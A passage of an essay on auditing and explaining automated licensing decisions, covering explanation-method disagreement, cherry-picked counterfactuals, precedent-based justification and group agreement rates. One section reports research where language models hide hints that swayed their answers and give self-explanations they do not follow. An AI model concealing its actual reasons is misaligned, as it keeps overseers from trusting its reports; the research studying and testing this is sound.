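These queries never raise a false alarm, because a score that doesn't depend on the feature never changes. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries find the bump 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly if several features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar test needs roughly 20,000 queries to exceed a 90% success rate, which is still practical for a model that scores thousands of files a minute.

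The formula doesn't apply to a model built from decision trees, because the model's score jumps from one value to another. No limit $L$ exists, and random queries could miss a narrow step. If the features have few possible values, the auditor can try every combination instead.

### Disagreement between methods

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies four explanation methods to the same prediction that a patient has diabetes. The method that uses only the model's slopes ranks a family history score as the most important feature. SHAP ranks glucose first and counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients count body mass index as evidence for diabetes, but LIME also emphasizes insulin, while Integrated Gradients emphasizes blood pressure.

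*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, which found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. The paper argues that this disagreement is often not a defect, because there is no reason to expect methods that compute different quantities to agree. It is more worrying if the same method gives different rankings on different runs with the same baseline and settings.

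That defence is sound for researchers, who can look up what each number measures. But a letter to an applicant usually lists only "the main factors", and the applicant can't tell whether these come from slopes, averages or a fitted sum. The office should name the quantity it calculated or, better, say what result a specific change to the file would produce.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

One refusal can have many true counterfactuals, so the office can choose which to disclose. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call it cherry-picking when a provider reports a counterfactual that doesn't come first under its own ranking rule. In their example, a lender, Bob, turns down Alice and tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have succeeded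 if only her gender had been different. Bob prefers explanations that change few features, so by his own rule he should have told her about gender.

Researchers used census records to test how well an auditor could detect explanations chosen to avoid changes to sex, relationship and marital status. An auditor with the full code, settings and ranking rule can rerun everything. Even so, under one ranking rule, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten explanations, although eight of the first hundred were worse than an available alternative.

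Detecting that explanations were selected is harder if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, because changing the seeds often affected the usual quality measures more than the selection did. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. Hinns and colleagues say detection is infeasible in almost every realistic setting if the auditor has only the explanations.

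They recommend that regulators and industries agree on methods, ranking rules and random seeds in advance. If a rerun reproduces the explanation exactly, that shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it, because the provider may have tried other procedures and not disclosed them. An office whose model uses a dozen features could remove much of this choice by listing every single-feature change that would have reversed the refusal.

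### Telling equally accurate models apart

Equally accurate models can refuse the same driver for different reasons, so an auditor would like to be able to distinguish them by their explanations. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether this is possible. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 and 27 models respectively.

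LIME ranked the same feature as most important for both members of 97% of the pairs of housing models and nearly all the pairs of wine models. SHAP ranked different features highest in 10% to 12% of pairs. The researchers then changed the features in these pairs slightly to test whether each model was more sensitive to the feature SHAP had ranked highest for it. This was not the case in 76% of the differing housing pairs and 66% of the differing wine pairs.

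Most of the differences between the SHAP explanations therefore didn't match differences in how the models responded to small changes in the input. This counts against using SHAP to compare models, though Shapley values also depend on how a model behaves far from the case, which small changes can't show. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether LIME's uniform explanations were correct because one feature dominated every model, or whether LIME smoothed over real differences.

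Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found much more variety across different types of model on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons where two models gave a person the same prediction, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. Tree-based models agreed more with each other than with logistic regression, a type of weighted sum. For defendants whom both types rated as high-risk, prior convictions typically ranked first in the tree model XGBoost and age ranked first in logistic regression. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also reports different SHAP rankings for equally accurate models.

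Thackshanaramana calls this a lottery. That criticism of SHAP is a little harsh, because good explanations of different models should differ. But the defendant is right to find it odd that the stated reason depends on which type of model the developer happened to choose.

Researchers also need a way to check whether an explanation fits the particular model it describes. Some tests compare explanations with a fixed "ground truth", such as a model's weights. Rawal and colleagues show that several of these tests compare only order and sign, so the same explanation scores well for a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and for one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3.

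The AXE test takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the past cases most similar to the applicant's on those features alone. If the explanation is good, the model's outputs for these cases should predict its output for the applicant. An operator can deliberately make computed explanations misleading, and AXE's developers tried the test on ten models where this had been done. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones every time, while two older measures failed in half of the trials.

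AXE would work poorly on the taxi files in which every applicant with missing documents was also born abroad. An explanation citing birthplace would score as well as one citing missing documents, whichever the model used.

Popoola and Sheppard claim that post-hoc methods, by their structure, cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. They imagine two applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get a loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Comparing outcomes would not reveal this difference. They argue that ruling out such differences requires assumptions about causes that the data can't supply. Someone who can query the model freely may still find an example of unequal treatment, and one clear example is enough for an investigation.

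### Letters written by a language model

An office might prefer an ordinary letter written by a language model over a chart of SHAP values. Sometimes the language model only describes a decision made by fixed rules. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested 20 models on this task, using rules that included those of American benefit programmes. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which alone disqualified them. The letter correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would still have been refused. Model B puts its applicant in the same position.

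Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the refusal. When several rules applied, the five most advanced models gave useful explanations in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest models in 23% to 70%. The rates fell as the number of separate reasons grew. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate for every open model that had much room to improve.

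These figures overstate how useful the letters are, because an explanation can cite the right facts without giving the right advice. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, following their advice exactly as written worked in only 8% to 56% of cases. Checking whether the cited reasons were true hardly helped find the failures. A strong language model found most of them when Arunkumar asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. An office that owns the rules can do even better by computing all the reasons and giving them to the language model.

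### Reasons for the model's own decision

If the language model also makes the decision, there is no separate set of rules to check the letter against. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and watching what the model does. In a hint test, they add a clue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the clue.

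In 2025, Yanda Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Across models, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training method than on size. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that encouraged consistency with an earlier answer.

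In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An oversight body should therefore ask for the preliminary reasoning as well as the letter. The exact rates deserve some caution, because Young also found that three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test closer to a licensing decision. A model judges a case, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict what it will do with a similar real case that differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. If $p_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $p_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

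$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

An improvement from 80% to 85% gives a gain of 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors.

The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the model decides. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

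In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, the numbers were still equal, but it swerved into the men. Such cases should worry anyone looking for discrimination, although in most of the data the misleading explanations were not especially linked to protected characteristics. In the income prediction task, changes in education and occupation led to misleading explanations more often than changes in sex or race.

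Researchers have also asked models to state what change would reverse their decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the models proposed either changes so large that they worked trivially or small ones that often failed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit model-written explanations. The result of running the changed file is easier to interpret than most of these measures, because it shows directly whether the decision changes.

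### Training on past written reasons

If the taxi office tried to solve the problem by training a language model on its officers' letters as well as their decisions, the model might learn to write like an officer without learning to reason like one.

Training usually adjusts the model so that the words of the old letters become more probable. A letter citing a serious complaint lowers the training error if officers tended to write such letters in similar cases. Training does not compare the letter with what produced the decision, so the model could learn to refuse drivers from district 7 and, separately, to mention complaints when it refuses someone.

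A model that writes its reasons before deciding could also learn to base its decision on them, which would be more useful. Training would favour this if officers really decided on the grounds they recorded, because those grounds would help to predict the decision. The model would have little to gain from relying on a stock phrase that officers chose after making up their minds, since the phrase would carry much less information.

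The closest evidence comes from studies of prompting and other kinds of training. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that prompts built around rationales made the models' explanations more like human ones but less faithful. Young cites a finding by Yanda Chen and others that when training increased models' use of hints, the models still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young also cites work in which explicitly rewarding consistent reasoning during training narrowed the gap. These results suggest that an office shouldn't expect faithful reasons simply from training a model to imitate old letters, but they don't show that such training must fail.

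An auditor can test the particular model by editing its reasons before it reaches a decision, for example by replacing "serious complaint" with "minor complaint", and seeing whether the decision changes. If it never does, the decision does not depend on those reasons. The auditor can also change only the district and compare both the letters and the decisions.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few features. If a separate explanation matched the opaque model in every case, the office could use it in place of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, an applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of the other 10%. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate,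 at least when the data is a table of meaningful features, as it is in a licensing office.

Recent figures on accuracy are mixed. Across Thackshanaramana's 24 datasets, logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the more complex tree models averaged 81.8% to 82.7%. In tests by Spieker and colleagues, no linear model came within 15% of the lowest error on either dataset. But Thackshanaramana used default settings, and neither study included short rule lists, so more accurate readable models may exist for these data.

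For the taxi office, "accuracy" also means agreement with the officers' decisions. An opaque model might gain three percentage points of accuracy by reproducing the officers' distrust of one district more precisely, and the office would be better off without that gain.

A more serious objection is that some models are too large to read even when every part is simple. Nobody can take in a sum with 800 weights, and free text doesn't come as a handful of named features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to extend the idea to language models by fixing in advance which concepts count and how to calculate each one's contribution. Separate training runs still produce different parameters, so, as the paper points out, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many that perform equally well.

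Readable rules are easier for applicants to exploit, but an office can keep the rules from the public and still show them to an oversight body.

A readable model can still contain weights that aren't justified. If the taxi office retrained its points-based model without applicants' home district, anyone could see whether it still subtracted points for a minor complaint, and a reader who had the licensing rules could quickly object. But if the weight for a driving school acted as a proxy for home district, the reader would need past applicants' addresses to notice.

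## Whether agreement with past decisions justifies new ones

If the taxi office's officers paid attention to where applicants lived, removing the home district from the model would lower its agreement with them. An office that relies on its 93% as a justification therefore has a reason to keep the district in. It relies on what might be called the argument from past practice, which goes roughly like this:

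- The officers had the authority to decide, and most of their decisions were right.
- The model reproduces their decisions.
- The office should treat like cases alike.
- So the model's decisions are justified.

The argument has some force if the officers' accuracy is known. Suppose they were known to be right in 95% of the 10,000 test cases. At worst, the officers were right in all 700 cases where the model differs from them, and the model copied all 500 of their mistakes, so it would be wrong 1,200 times and right in 88% of cases. At best, 500 of the 700 differences correct an officer's mistake and the other 200 are new mistakes, so the model would be right in 98% of cases. But the 95% figure needs separate evidence, because comparing the model with the officers doesn't measure how often the officers were right.

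The officers' authority can't justify a new decision either. An officer's refusal takes effect even if it is mistaken, until somebody overturns it, so the fact that it took effect is no evidence that it was right. It also settles only one driver's application, so a refusal in 2019 decided nothing about another driver who applies in 2026. Any power a model has to decide the new application must come from the law, not from the old files.

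The authority to make decisions also has limits. A medical school's staff may choose its students, but since at least 1976 British law has forbidden them to choose by race.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes a program that Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote to help choose which applicants to interview. The program was meant to save time and remove inconsistencies between the staff who made the choices. Franglen studied how they chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That figure isn't directly comparable with the taxi office's 93%, which is a share of matching decisions, but Franglen did by hand much what a training program does automatically.

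By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record.

Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, describes in a blog post how this came out. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and had seen nothing wrong. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns about discrimination, and a manager replied that such matters should stay confidential. In November 1986, Collier happened to pass an open door while Evans was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans changed the applicant on the screen to a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. Evans then changed the same applicant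 to a woman who was not white, and the score became 37. Low scores were better, and the second change would have lost the applicant an interview.

This test involves changing one fact and running the file again. It took a few minutes and revealed what the committee had missed.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to the editorial, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Hansard (1988), the official record of the British Parliament, notes that the school accepted the allegations as proven and changed its admissions procedures. It also offered places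 to three people it had turned down.

The program's correlation with the panel's gradings was no defence, because the program reproduced the panel's bias. The school could have said that the program only did what the panel had always done, and the editorial rightly says that it introduced no new bias and merely reflected the bias "already in the system". Suppose the panel had wrongly turned down 60 of the 2,000 applicants and the number of interviews was fixed, so that 60 other people took their places. A fair program would have differed from the panel on 120 applicants, or 6%. Whenever Franglen compared two versions of the program with the panel's gradings, the fairer one would have tended to look worse.

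Anyone who knew that the panel discriminated could therefore treat the high correlation as evidence that the program did too. It wasn't proof, because a fair program could still have matched the panel on the other 94%. The scores of 19 and 37 were much stronger evidence.

Comparing St George's with other schools would not have shown whether its admissions were fair. About 12% of its students had names that didn't sound European, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and the editorial found this more worrying than reassuring because of what it suggested about the other schools. Neither percentage is very informative without knowing who applied. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form, since a school can't monitor how it treats a group if it doesn't know which applicants belong to that group.

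### Agreement rates by group

The taxi office has a similar problem with its 93%. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 test applicants have a foreign driving licence, and the office counts matching decisions separately for them.

| Applicants | Test cases | Same decision as the officer | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign driving licence | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 9,200 | 8,820 | 95.9% |
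| All | 10,000 | 9,300 | 93% |

Applicants with foreign licences are 8% of the total but account for 320 of the 700 mismatches (46%). The model does not reliably reproduce the officers' decisions for this group.

The agreement rate also doesn't show which way the mismatches went. Suppose the officers granted taxi licences to 560 of the 800 applicants. The model refused 300 of those 560 and licensed 20 people the officers had refused, so it licensed 280 in total, half as many as the officers did. Licensing all 800 applicants without reviewing their files would have matched the officers' decisions more often, in 560 cases, or 70%.

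Agreement rates for small groups need more caution because they are less precise. The model matched the officers in 480 of 800 cases, a rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 63%. If it had matched them in 24 of 40 cases, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from roughly 45% to 75%. An office that reports rates by group should also report the number of cases in each group.

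A high agreement rate in a group is less reassuring than a low rate is worrying. The low rate for foreign licences shows that the model fails to reproduce the officers' decisions in those cases, but a rate of 98% in district 7 would not show that the officers' decisions there were sound.

Even these rates cover too many applicants to answer one complaint. The driver in the running example scored 0.41. If the model is well calibrated, the officers licensed about 41% of the test applicants with that score, so refusing all of them matches the officers' decisions only about 59% of the time. The overall agreement rate can still be 93% because most applicants score close to 0 or 1, where the officers nearly always decided the same way. When the oversight body asks about this driver, the office should quote the 59% figure.

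### Treating like cases alike

The same figure is a problem for the idea that the office is treating like cases alike. Officers licensed about 41 of every 100 past applicants with this driver's score and refused about 59, so either decision would treat the driver differently from some of them.

The licensing agency could reply that it wants to end this inconsistency between officers, and that everyone with the same score will now get the same answer, whichever officer handles the file. Consistency does make favouritism harder, and a model that copies officials' usual pattern can do better than the officials, as the predicted judge did in the New York bail study. People also make plans based on past practice. A driver who has seen several colleagues get a licence despite one minor complaint may buy a car before applying.

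Administrative law does not always require public bodies to follow their past decisions. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the US Supreme Court said that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy. It may need more detailed reasons if people have relied on the old one. English courts treat consistency as desirable but not as an absolute rule. In a 2018 case about fines for fixing tobacco prices, a regulator had repaid one company because of a mistaken assurance. The UK Supreme Court held that the regulator did not have to repeat the mistake for the other companies.

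These principles help a driver challenge a refusal more than they help the office defend one. If officers had licensed 95 of the last 100 drivers with the same record, refusing this one would depart from the office's practice, and the office should explain why. If they had refused 95 of the 100 because of where the drivers lived, another such refusal would match past practice but still be unlawful.

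Treating like cases alike also requires deciding which cases are alike. Under the licensing rules, two drivers with the same record are alike wherever they live, but the readable model separates them by 0.15 if one lives in a district that counts against the driver. The model also treats two drivers as identical if both have "one minor complaint", although an officer reading the complaints might see that one was about a late pickup and the other about a near miss. Anyone who applies the principle has to start from the rules and the full files, and may well end up objecting to the model.

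### How a precedent differs from a label

The office's archive differs from the case law that courts use to decide new cases, because one officer's decision doesn't normally bind another officer and a label lacks most of what makes a precedent useful.

Most obviously, agreement with past decisions does not provide a reason. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, describe two models of precedent developed by the philosopher John Horty. In the result model, a past decision shows only that all the facts supporting it together outweighed the facts against it. In the reason model, the judge also states which of the supporting facts were enough.

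Suppose an officer refused a driver who had ten years' experience, a serious complaint and two speeding fines. If the officer wrote that the complaint alone was enough, that reason also counts against a later driver with the same experience and a serious complaint but no fines. If the officer recorded only a 0 for refusal, the later driver's case remains open, because the fines may have made the difference. Training labels, like that 0, record the outcome but not the reason. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, note that training examples fit the result model easily but not the reason model.

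A lawyer can also distinguish a precedent, which means pointing to a difference that makes it a poor guide to the new case. The later driver's lawyer would mention the missing fines. An applicant scored by a trained model has no single precedent to distinguish, because the score usually depends on thousands of files at once.

Finally, courts can overrule precedents. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds dates and a hierarchy of courts to the formal models. In its worked example, three earlier cases apply to a new dispute, two decided for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. The highest court later overruled one of the plaintiff's two cases. A lower court decided the other contrary to a ruling that bound it, so under the paper's definitions it isn't binding either. That leaves only the defendant's case, although counting labels would have favored the plaintiff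 two to one.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) develops a logic that could eventually help software check a classifier's outputs against precedent. It formalises the principle that when precedents conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. To apply a similar rule, the taxi office would need to know who made each decision, when, and whether an appeal reversed it.

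### Horty's result model

The result model uses less information than a court would, but it defines precisely what it means for past decisions to require a particular outcome. It formalises a fortiori reasoning, or reasoning "with even stronger reason". If an officer refused a driver with one complaint, a driver with two complaints who is no better in any other respect should also expect a refusal.

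The model describes each case by its value on several dimensions, such as years of experience and number of complaints. Every dimension has a direction. More experience favours a licence and more complaints favour a refusal. Let $G(d)$ be the value of dimension $d$ in a past case and $F(d)$ its value in a new one, and write $G(d) \preceq_s F(d)$ if the new value favours outcome $s$ at least as much as the old value does. A past case with facts $G$ and outcome $s$ forces the same outcome for $F$ if

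$$G(d) \preceq_s F(d) \quad \text{for every dimension } d$$

Take three past cases:

| Past case | Years of experience | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | Refused |
| B | 4 | 0 | Granted |
| C | 3 | 2 | Granted |

If A and B are the only past cases, the office must refuse a new driver with five years of experience and two complaints, because that driver has less experience and more complaints than the driver refused in A. The office is free to decide either way on a driver with eight years of experience and one complaint. This driver has more experience than the driver in A, which weakens the case for refusal, and more complaints than the driver in B, which weakens the case for a licence.

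Adding C makes the set of cases inconsistent, which means it forces both outcomes for the same facts. The driver with five years and two complaints has more experience than C and no more complaints, so C forces a licence, but A still forces a refusal. The conflict arises because an officer licensed C after an officer had refused A, who had more experience and fewer complaints.

If the archive is inconsistent, the office can cite A to defend a refusal, and the driver can cite C to demand a licence. A court would try to resolve the conflict by distinguishing or overruling one of the cases, but the result model has no such step. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that adding cases never removes a constraint, so a thousand more refusals of drivers like A would not cancel C. In training, those refusals would outweigh C. Neither method involves checking whether the officer was right about C.

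The rule can also be too weak. The driver in case A had six years of experience, so that precedent would not apply to a driver with seven, even one with nine complaints.

### Finding a precedent for the model's output

Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, propose a method the office might use to justify its model's decisions with this reasoning. The method needs the training data and the model's output, but no access to the model. It shows the assumptions under which somebody could justify a decision, but Prakken and Ratsma are clear that it can't show how the model reached that decision.

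The method is a game between two players. The defender supports the model's output by citing the most similar past case with the same outcome. The attacker responds by pointing out a relevant difference or citing a past case with the opposite outcome. The defender can answer that something else makes up for the difference, for example, that the driver's extra years of experience matter less because of a recent speeding fine. The defender wins if the attacker runs out of moves. If a past case already forces the model's outcome, the defender wins by citing it.

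Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on data about customers leaving a telephone company and about university admissions. For each prediction by a trained model, they checked whether the data contained a past case with the same outcome and no relevant differences.

| Data | Such a case exists, correct predictions | Such a case exists, incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers, 500 cases | 75.55% | 59.34% |
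| Telephone customers, full data | 96.88% | 93.51% |
| University admissions | 95.09% | 68.75% |

With the full customer data, a perfect-looking precedent was available for 96.88% of right predictions and 93.51% of wrong ones, so finding one raises the odds that a prediction is right by only about 4%. For admissions, it raises them by about 38%, which is more useful but still modest. Prakken and Ratsma attribute the customer result to a large set of cases with many inconsistencies.

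The taxi archive is larger still, with 40,000 training files. Suppose its officers had decided each one by tossing a coin, and that each file has 20 yes-or-no features, all independent and equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. For an applicant with ten favourable features and ten unfavourable ones, a past refusal forces a refusal only if the earlier driver had all ten of the applicant's favourable features, which happens on average once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ files. About 20 of the 20,000 refusals will qualify, and by the same reasoning about 20 past grants force a licence. The office could therefore cite about 20 precedents for either decision by its model, even though its officers had decided at random.

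The rules of the game let the defender reply that a difference doesn't matter without naming anything that makes up for it. Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), explain that this guarantees a win for the defender, so the method can justify any prediction of any model. An oversight body that receives such a justification should therefore check whether the defender cites a past case with no relevant differences, which at least shows something about the archive, or merely insists that a difference is irrelevant, which shows nothing.

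Peters and colleagues also reverse the method and use the game to make the decision. In this version, a strength makes up for a weakness only if a stated preference allows it, and the game can end with no justified outcome or with two. They then choose whichever outcome is more common in the data, though they regard the lack of a justified outcome as informative in itself. A licensing office could make better use of that information by sending drivers with no justified outcome to an officer.

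The preferences need checking as well. In these experiments they came from SHAP scores, and one group of features outranked another if it was more than three times as important by those scores. If officers had paid a lot of attention to the home district, a statistical ranking would let a good address make up for a complaint. An office would have to take its preferences from the licensing rules instead.

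*Model- and data-agnostic justifications with a fortiori case-based argumentation* evaluates a variant of its method for people who don't have the labelled training data. The variant uses the model's earlier outputs as precedents. This could reveal inconsistencies in the model's decisions, but it would be circular as a justification, since the office would be defending one automated refusal by citing others.

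### Consistency in the COMPAS data

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how well real data fit the a fortiori rule. They used records of 5,873 people whom the COMPAS risk tool had scored, with labels for whether each person reoffended within two years. Only 8% of the cases were consistent, meaning no other case forced the opposite outcome.

A few unusual people caused most of this. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend. About 69% of the people in the data appeared no riskier than he was on any dimension, so his case alone forced the outcome "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people, of whom 1,765 did reoffend. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who did reoffend, and her case forced the opposite outcome for thousands of others.

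The labels here record people's behaviour, and people don't follow precedent when deciding whether to commit a crime. When van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the data to age and previous offences, and replaced the labels with the output of a simple rule based on those two facts, the data became fully consistent. Officers' decisions probably fall between these two cases in consistency, because officers try to treat similar drivers similarly.

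Low consistency doesn't always mean that the decisions were erratic. In a test on the invented hospital-visit benefit that Steging and colleagues used, only 48.5% of the cases were consistent, although the labels contained no mistakes. The a fortiori rule assumes that a higher value on a given dimension always favours the same outcome, but a long distance to the hospital helps an applicant whose spouse is an out-patient and counts against one whose spouse is an in-patient. Consistency rose to 100% after the dimensions that broke this assumption were removed and the cases were relabelled to match.

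A companion study, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), examined the risk scores that COMPAS itself had produced. The scores looked almost entirely inconsistent, which the study attributes to inputs missing from the public data. For instance, someone with fewer previous offences might have had a higher score because of a drug problem that the data doesn't show. A taxi applicant who compares published decisions could have the same problem.

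They then looked at the level of supervision that COMPAS recommends, which depends mainly on its own risk scores. These recommendations were 84% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with the simplified scores from 1 to 10 that COMPAS derives from them. That should be impossible, because simplifying scores can add conflicts but not remove them. An error in the data caused this. One man with a raw score of 0.14 had a simplified score of 7, while another with a raw score of 0.11 had an 8. Researchers had used these data for years, apparently without noticing the error.

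An auditor could similarly search the model's decisions at the taxi office for a driver who was refused despite being at least as good on every dimension as one who was licensed. The search needs no access to the model's inner workings, and the auditor can ask the office to explain each pair it finds.

But someone first has to choose each dimension's direction. Van Woerkom and colleagues mostly did this by fitting a statistical model to the labels. If the taxi office did the same, living in district 7 could count in favour of refusal just because officers had refused people from there. A model that penalised the district would then pass the test. The directions should come from the licensing rules, which also determine which dimensions to leave out.

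### When the law or the applicants change

Everything so far assumes that officers were deciding the same question in the past as the model is now. Suppose the office once had to refuse anyone who had been banned from driving in the past five years, and the council then changed the rule to cover only current bans. A driver whose ban ended three years ago now applies. Officers refused every similar driver in the archive, correctly under the old rule. The model refuses this driver too, with a score close to 0 and near-perfect agreement with the officers, but the refusal is unlawful under the new rule.

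A court or council can override any number of old decisions with a single new one, but retraining a model on past decisions works much more slowly. Suppose the archive contains 400 refusals of drivers with expired bans, and officers license 50 such drivers in the first year under a new rule. If the office retrains the model on all 450 files, only 11% of them will show a license being granted. A model that learns this share perfectly will give the next such driver a score of 0.11 and recommend refusal. The office has to remove or relabel the 400 old files, which it can find only if the records show that the ban was the reason for refusal.

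Nobody could detect the problem from the test results either. The 10,000 test files come from the same years as the training files, so the agreement rate stays at 93% whatever the council does.

The same thing happens when different people start to apply. In the test files, 8% of applicants had a foreign driving licence, and the model matched the officers in 60% of their cases. If their share rises to 30% and the rate for each group stays the same, overall agreement falls to

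$$0.30 \times 60\% + 0.70 \times 95.9\% \approx 85\%$$

The model hasn't changed, and the office can still truthfully report that it scored 93% in the developer's test. The fall may also be larger, since the new applicants may come from countries that hardly appear in the archive. The office won't see this in its own figures, because its officers no longer decide these applications and so there are no new human decisions to compare with the model's.

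## What evidence can justify a current decision

The office can still ask for new human decisions. It can also check the model in ways that don't depend on its officers' past decisions. It could follow the drivers it licenses over time, compare the model's mistakes across groups, or run altered files through the model.

### Following the licensed drivers

To validate the model against outcomes, the office picks an event it wants to prevent, such as a serious accident within two years. It records each new driver's score, waits, and checks whether drivers with lower scores had more accidents. A common summary is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen driver who had no accident scored higher than a randomly chosen driver who had one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

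An outside evaluation can find that a model performs much worse than its developer claimed. In 2017 the American health software company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, with a claimed AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63 (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, *Against Predictive Optimization*, 2023). The office should also compare its model with a much simpler one. In another study they cite, a formula with two features predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

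The office sees outcomes only for drivers it licenses. Where the rules leave it a choice, it could learn more by granting one-year licences to a random half of its borderline applicants. Suppose 30 of 200 such drivers (15%) get a serious complaint, compared with 10 of 200 ordinary drivers (5%). The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16. Serious accidents are much rarer. At a rate of 1%, the office would expect two among 200 drivers and learn almost nothing about accident risk. The experiment would also put passengers at risk.

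Outcomes also depend on what people did about the risk. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower chance of readmission for patients with asthma. Those patients did better because doctors more often put them in intensive care. Similarly, if the taxi office supervised every driver with a complaint for six months, those drivers might have fewer accidents, and complaints would look harmless.

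Accident records can't show who qualifies for a licence unless the rules make accident risk the test. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that developers answer questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate. The taxi rules mention a driving ban and a serious complaint. A model could predict accidents very accurately from a driver's age and still give the office no ground for refusing a young driver.

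### Comparing mistakes between groups

Error rates by group need to be measured against something other than the officers' past decisions. Otherwise, they only show how often the model's output differs from those decisions. Suppose reviewers carefully establish which applicants qualify in two groups of 1,000. The model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.2. In both groups, 90% of applicants who score 0.9 qualify, as do 20% of those who score 0.2.

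| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9, licensed | 800, of whom 720 qualify | 400, of whom 360 qualify |
| Score 0.2, refused | 200, of whom 40 qualify | 600, of whom 120 qualify |
| Qualified applicants refused | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 120 of 480 (25%) |
| Unqualified applicants licensed | 80 of 240 (33%) | 40 of 520 (7.7%) |

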